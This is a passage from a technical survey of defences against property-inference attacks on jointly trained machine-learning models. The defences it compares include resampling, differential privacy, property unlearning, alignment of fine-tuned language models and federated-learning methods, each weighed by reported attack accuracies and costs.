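advantage ≤ Δ × W

where Δ is the largest remaining difference between the groups' rates, and W measures how much the groups' shares differ between the two possible make-ups. If the rates differ by 5 points at most and the shares by 34, the advantage is at most 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017, so the attacker does barely better than guessing. To reduce Δ, the trainer continues training the finished model on data with the opposite make-up and penalises unequal errors. On US census data, the gap that the attacker exploits fell from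 about 15% to under 4%.

However, the proof equates the attacker's advantage with the difference in how often the model gives a positive answer for the two populations, and an attacker can use much more than that. Zhang and colleagues' attack combines the model's probabilities for hundreds of chosen records. Two classifiers can flag the same number of people in every group and still give different probabilities for individual customers, so Naidu's formula does not limit what such an attack can learn.

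## Which practical defences reduce the leakage, and what do they cost?

No accurate classifier has yet been proven to hide a fact about a whole dataset, such as bank B's share of high earners, so B has to consider defences that researchers have tested but not proved. A useful defence should work even when bank A knows about it, reduce accuracy only slightly, and not require either bank to see the pooled data.

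The condition about A's knowledge is strict in pooled training. Both banks agree on the training program, so A can build any defence in that program into its shadow models. Many tests use an attacker who does not do this, so their results overstate how well the defences would protect the two banks.

### Removing the attribute

The banks could delete the income column before training. This takes little work, but it usually lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' attacker by only a few points. The attacker had also deleted the column from the shadow models' data.

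*Lessons Learned* reports a better result. On census data, removing the sensitive attribute lowered the accuracy of a white-box attack from 91.5% to 63.5%. Attack accuracy fell to 63% with k-anonymity, which coarsens the values until every row looks like at least k − 1 others, and to 61.5% when the models were trained on an artificial table that imitates the real one. The models' own accuracy dropped by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the attacker used shadow models trained on unaltered data, and the team expects the protection to weaken once an attacker adapts them. The lack of adaptation probably explains much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' result.

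A more thorough method also removes the traces that the attribute leaves in other columns. An encoder, a small neural network, turns each record into a list of numbers. A second network tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the list, and the encoder is trained to make it fail while keeping the list useful for the main task. This training targets only that second network, so a different one may still recover the attribute. Zhang and colleagues note that such methods offer no worst-case guarantee, and that researchers in an earlier study recovered attributes from lists that this kind of training had supposedly cleaned. The banks would also need an encoder before they start. They could train it on public data and run it on their own records, or train it under MPC with considerable extra overhead.

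### Noise and resampling

Suri and colleagues compared several defences on a model that predicts income from census data. The attacker had to tell whether women made up 50% of the training data or some other share. The table gives averages over ten other shares. The last column gives the results when the attacker applied the same defence to its shadow models. A dash means the team reported no such test.

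| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack accuracy, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% | – |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |
| Flipping 20% of the labels | 77.3% | 78.9% | – |
| Flipping 40% of the labels | 74.9% | 70.0% | – |
| Dropping records until the groups are equal | 77.5% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
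| Duplicating records until the groups are equal | 77.3% | 51.9% | – |

Differential privacy helped only against an attacker whose shadow models were trained without noise, because those models no longer resembled the noisy one. An attacker who added the same noise was right more often than against the undefended model. The parties in a pooled project have to agree on the noise, so bank A would always be able to make its shadow models match.

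A party can flip labels in its own table, deliberately giving some training records the wrong answer. This reduced the accuracy of both the attack and the model. On the X-ray images, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the attack's accuracy only from 99.8% to 95.7%, and on photographs of celebrities, flipping 40% left the classifier barely better than chance. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, was worse. At moderate strength it raised the attack's accuracy on the photographs from 85.3% to 88.3%, and it weakened the attack substantially only at a strength that cut the classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 75.7%.

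Resampling worked best. Each party resamples its own table to an agreed ratio before training, so nobody has to see the pooled data. If 20% of a party's 2,000 records describe women and the agreed ratio is 50:50, the party keeps all 400 of the women's records and a random 400 of the men's.

But the protection on census data almost vanished against an attacker who copied the procedure. It held on the X-ray images, where this attacker was right 50.0% of the time, and partly held on the photographs, where the attacker was right 64.7% of the time. The size of the training set is a likely reason. The table with 20% women shrinks to 800 records, while one that was balanced from the start keeps all 2,000, and models trained on fewer records give less stable answers.

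The banks would reveal the size of their resampled datasets directly, because MPC usually discloses how many records each party contributes. Suppose bank B has 50,000 customers, 30,000 of them high earners. Dropping high earners to reach a 50:50 split leaves 40,000 records. If bank A knows that B has 50,000 customers, it can work out that the smaller group has 20,000 members, so B's share of high earners is either 40% or 60%.

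B can prevent this if the banks also agree on the number of records. If each contributes 15,000 high earners and 15,000 others, A learns only that B has at least 15,000 customers in each group. If B picks the records at random and high earners have the same characteristics whatever their share, the resampled table no longer depends on the share, so no attack on the classifier can recover it, however much the attacker knows. Suri and colleagues did not test this version.

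This defence requires B to leave out records. Of 200 customers whom B has flagged, between 100 and 150 would remain, although the banks are pooling their data because confirmed cases are scarce. The loss is even greater for rare attributes. If B had only 1,000 high earners, a 50:50 ratio would leave 2,000 records. An agreed share of 5%, closer to what both banks might expect, would leave 20,000.

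Duplicating records avoids this loss, but Suri and colleagues warn that an attacker could notice the repetition, for instance because the model becomes unusually accurate for one group. Copies also weaken differential privacy, since three copies of a customer's record triple that customer's privacy budget.

Both kinds of resampling can also affect groups unequally. On the X-ray images, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) changed by as much as 20% in opposite directions for different groups.

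If A knows some of B's customers, it can also use membership inference against resampling. In the example with 20% women, B keeps every woman but only a quarter of the men. If A knew a few hundred of the original records, it could test which ones were still in the training data and calculate the original share of women from the difference between women and men. This hardly worked with real membership attacks. On census data it was right 57.1% of the time, about as often as the uninformed attack. It was right 65.9% of the time on the X-ray images, but there the largest set of known records was about 15% of B's data.

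### When the hidden share depends on something else

Resampling assumes that each group has the same makeup at every party, which may not be true. Suppose 30% of patients over 65 have diabetes and 10% of younger ones do. In one hospital, 60% of patients are over 65, so 22% have diabetes. In another, 20% are over 65, so 14% have diabetes. If both hospitals delete every patient with diabetes, older patients make up 54% of the rest in the first hospital and 16% in the second. Anyone who knows how common diabetes is at each age can use these figures to calculate each hospital's original diabetes rate.

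Wang and colleagues reject deleting sensitive records for this reason, so their rewriting method, QuanText, also changes the attributes connected with the secret, altering as few as possible. For example, a tweet that welcomes climate policy might become critical of it but keep phrases such as "clean energy". Under its ideal conditions, the guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the method.

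The language model that rewrites the private texts has to process them, so a hospital should run it on its own machines. A more serious drawback is that rewriting could teach a medical model something false, for example by changing a patient's sex from male to female while keeping the symptoms and the doctor's advice, whereas changing the mood of a tweet does little harm.

### Changing the finished model

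Other defences alter the trained parameters instead of the data. One early proposal multiplies the weights leading into a neuron by a constant and divides the weights leading out of it by the same constant, which changes the parameters of a ReLU network without changing its outputs. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this cannot stop an attacker who uses only the outputs. An attacker who reads the parameters can apply the same random scaling to their shadow models.

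Property unlearning, which *Lessons Learned* introduced, changes the model more substantially:

1. The model's owner plays the attacker, trains shadow models for each possible make-up and trains a meta-classifier on their parameters.
2. It applies the meta-classifier to the real model. The result might be 92% for one make-up and 8% for the other.
3. It adjusts the real model's parameters in small steps, as in training, until the result is close to 50% for each.

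Unlearning defeated the meta-classifier in all three test tasks and lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. It took 3 to 15 seconds, but the preparation took about nine hours on the team's processor for simple networks, because they trained 2,000 shadow models for each of the two training-data make-ups, at 8 seconds per model.

The protection did not carry over to other attackers. The team unlearned the property from 200 models against 15 different meta-classifiers in turn, then attacked the models with five new ones. Some still identified the property correctly in most or all of the models. Others were wrong with high confidence, because the repeated unlearning had changed the models too much.

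An analysis of two meta-classifiers explained why. Although trained in the same way, they relied on different weights of the same model. A standard method for plotting similar objects close together also separated the models fairly well by the make-up of their training data, without being given that information. A simple rule based on the plot was right for 87% of the models that recognise digits and 72% of those that classify faces. The make-up of the data therefore affects parameters throughout the network, so an attacker who can't use some of them can use others.

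Unlearning consists of ordinary training steps, so the banks could in principle run it under MPC before anyone receives the classifier. They would have to prepare the meta-classifier on auxiliary data, since neither bank holds the pooled table.

### Teaching a language model to write a chosen ratio

*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* proposes a defence for fine-tuned language models. The owner picks a public target, such as 50% women, and trains the finished model further until the texts it writes match that ratio. The team tried two common training methods:

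- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more likely. If the model writes about too few women, the texts about women are the preferred ones.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write a batch of texts, rewards those that move the ratio towards the target and makes them more likely. It repeats this with the updated model until the ratio is within 3 points of the target.

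The table covers Llama-1 models tuned on whole conversations between patients and doctors. It gives the attacker's error in percentage points. A larger error means better protection, up to 13 points, the error of an attacker who always answers 50%. F1 measures the quality of the model's replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Error, sampling attack | Error, word-frequency attack | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
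| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Dropping training records to reach 50% | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Changing the randomness of word choice | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both forms of alignment stopped the sampling attack. The word-frequency attack became less accurate but still revealed some information, because alignment controls how many texts describe women and affects individual words only indirectly. An error above 13 points, as with DPO, gives no extra protection, because an attacker who knows about the target can ignore the ratio and guess.

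The original Llama-1 had an F1 score of 0.846 without any medical tuning, so F1 would not show whether alignment had undone what the tuning taught. The medical calculation test is more informative because tuning raised the model's accuracy on it from 17.1% to 37.4%. DPO left accuracy at 36.8% and GRPO at 37.0%, while dropping records reduced it to 34.9%.

Changing how randomly a model chooses words lowers the quality of its output and is easy to evade. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* warns that this defence may fail against an attacker who knows the usual randomness setting or holds the model's weights, as every participant in federated learning does.

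The alignment is also weaker for openings that it did not train on. The team tried four new ones, including a role-play in which somebody explains a health problem. The sampling attack's error was 4.2 points without a defence, 11.7 with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO. The frequencies of several words still varied with the training data. Across the models, the correlation between the frequency of "her" and the share of women was above 0.9 after either method. For "his", the correlation was −0.93 before the defence and +0.54 after DPO, so DPO reversed the connection but did not remove it. The word-frequency attack in these tests used ordinary shadow models, but an attacker who aligned its own shadow models in the same way could probably learn the new connections.

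GRPO can handle several properties at once. One test set a public target of 5% for both digestive and mental disorders. Digestive disorders made up 12.7% of the training data, and GRPO raised the attack's error from 0.8 to 4.9 points. For mental disorders, the error fell from 2.9 to 1.3 points, but only because the true share, 5.1%, was close to the target.

When several hospitals train a model together through federated learning, each one receives the unaligned model after every round, so aligning it only at the end is too late to prevent leakage among them. MPC and trusted hardware can keep the model hidden until alignment is complete. On the medical dialogues, GRPO used 500 texts per round, and a second model had to label them all. This work would be extremely slow under MPC, but trusted hardware could do it at close to normal speed.

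### Defences for federated learning

Secure aggregation is the standard precaution in federated learning. According to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, it protects less than differential privacy but does not reduce accuracy and adds little computation.

*NOSnoop* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence that changes the updates participants share. It uses meta-learning, in which the participants train a common starting point that each can adapt to its own data with a few examples, rather than one finished model. In every round, each participant adapts the current model to one part of its data, the support set, and keeps the result to itself. It then measures the adapted model's errors on another part, the query set, and shares only the corrections computed from these errors.

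If the sensitive property is irrelevant to the task, the participant puts all records with that property into the support set, so the shared corrections come only from records without it. If the property helps with the task, the records have to appear in both sets, and the participant trains a feature extractor against a second network trained to detect the property, much like the encoder described above.

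The attacker in these tests had to detect whether a training batch contained any records with the property. Its score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.93 without a defence. With the defence, it fell to 0.50 when the property was irrelevant and 0.51 when it was relevant. When the property was relevant, the defended model's accuracy was 80%, compared with 82.6% without a defence and 52.9% with differential privacy at ε = 5. *Defend Against Property Inference Attack for Flight Operations Data Sharing*, by Lei, Li and colleagues, combines meta-learning with artificial data for airline records and reports an attack score of 0.51 and a model accuracy of 96.3%.

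These are good results for a narrow problem. Suri and colleagues criticise NOSnoop for addressing only whether a batch contains sensitive data. Bank A wants to know a proportion, and it can also study the finished model, which NOSnoop was not built to protect.

### Limiting access

Some precautions, such as keeping the parameters secret, need no change to the data or the model. Secrecy does little against Suri and colleagues' voting attack, but it lets the operator count and restrict queries.

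Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, gives an attacker less information. On the celebrity photographs, it lowered the attack's average accuracy from 85.3% to 77.8%. The attacker can recover some of that accuracy by making ten slightly altered copies of each record and averaging the predicted classes. This raised accuracy to 79.3% on the photographs and to 80.5% on census data, where the attack reached 82.5% with full probabilities. The restriction would also make the model less useful to money-laundering investigators, who use the probabilities to decide which cases to examine first.

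The attacks need only a few hundred queries, so a limit low enough to stop them would also prevent a bank from screening its customers, which takes far more. A limit would mainly hinder the method that uses ten altered copies, because it needs ten times as many queries.

Each partner has less influence on the model in a larger group, and newcomers are less exposed if they join together. If banks C, D and E join in the same update, A can estimate only their average. Updating less often also gives A fewer versions to compare, but the model goes out of date, which is a drawback when criminals change their methods. Deleting old versions from the server helps only if A has not already run a fixed list of queries on them and saved the answers.

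A contract can forbid A from analysing the classifier for facts about B's customers, require it to delete old versions, and fix the ratio and number of records that each bank contributes. B could hardly detect a breach, but the ban is still worth having because it would support a trade-secret claim.

### The defences compared

Researchers have run differentially private training, SIGuard and SafeNet's voting under MPC. Tests of the other defences in the table used ordinary, unencrypted models. Several of these need no MPC version, because each party applies them to its own records beforehand. "Proved" means a mathematical guarantee exists, "measured" means researchers have tested the defence against attacks, and "proposed" means neither is the case. A dash means none of the work described here addresses that kind of leakage.

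| Defence | Record-level leakage | Aggregate leakage | Under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | Proved | Measured: fails against an informed attacker | Yes |
| SIGuard | Measured: weak against LiRA | – | Yes |
| One model per party, with noisy votes | Proved, but weaker with every query | Proved, but weaker with every query | Voting yes, noise no |
| Distribution privacy | – | Proved for published statistics | No |
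| Removing the attribute | – | Measured: usually little effect | Not needed |
| Encoder that omits the attribute | – | Proposed | No |
| Resampling to an agreed ratio | – | Measured: strong, but an informed attacker can overcome it | Not needed |
| Resampling to an agreed ratio and number | – | Proposed | Not needed |
| QuanText (text only) | – | Proved under ideal conditions, and measured | Not needed |
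| Property unlearning | – | Measured: stops only the attacker it trained against | No |
| Alignment (language models only) | – | Measured: partial | No |
| NOSnoop (federated learning only) | – | Measured: hides whether a batch contains the property | No |
| Returning only the class | – | Measured: small effect | No |
| Joining in groups, fewer updates, contracts | – | Proposed | Not needed |
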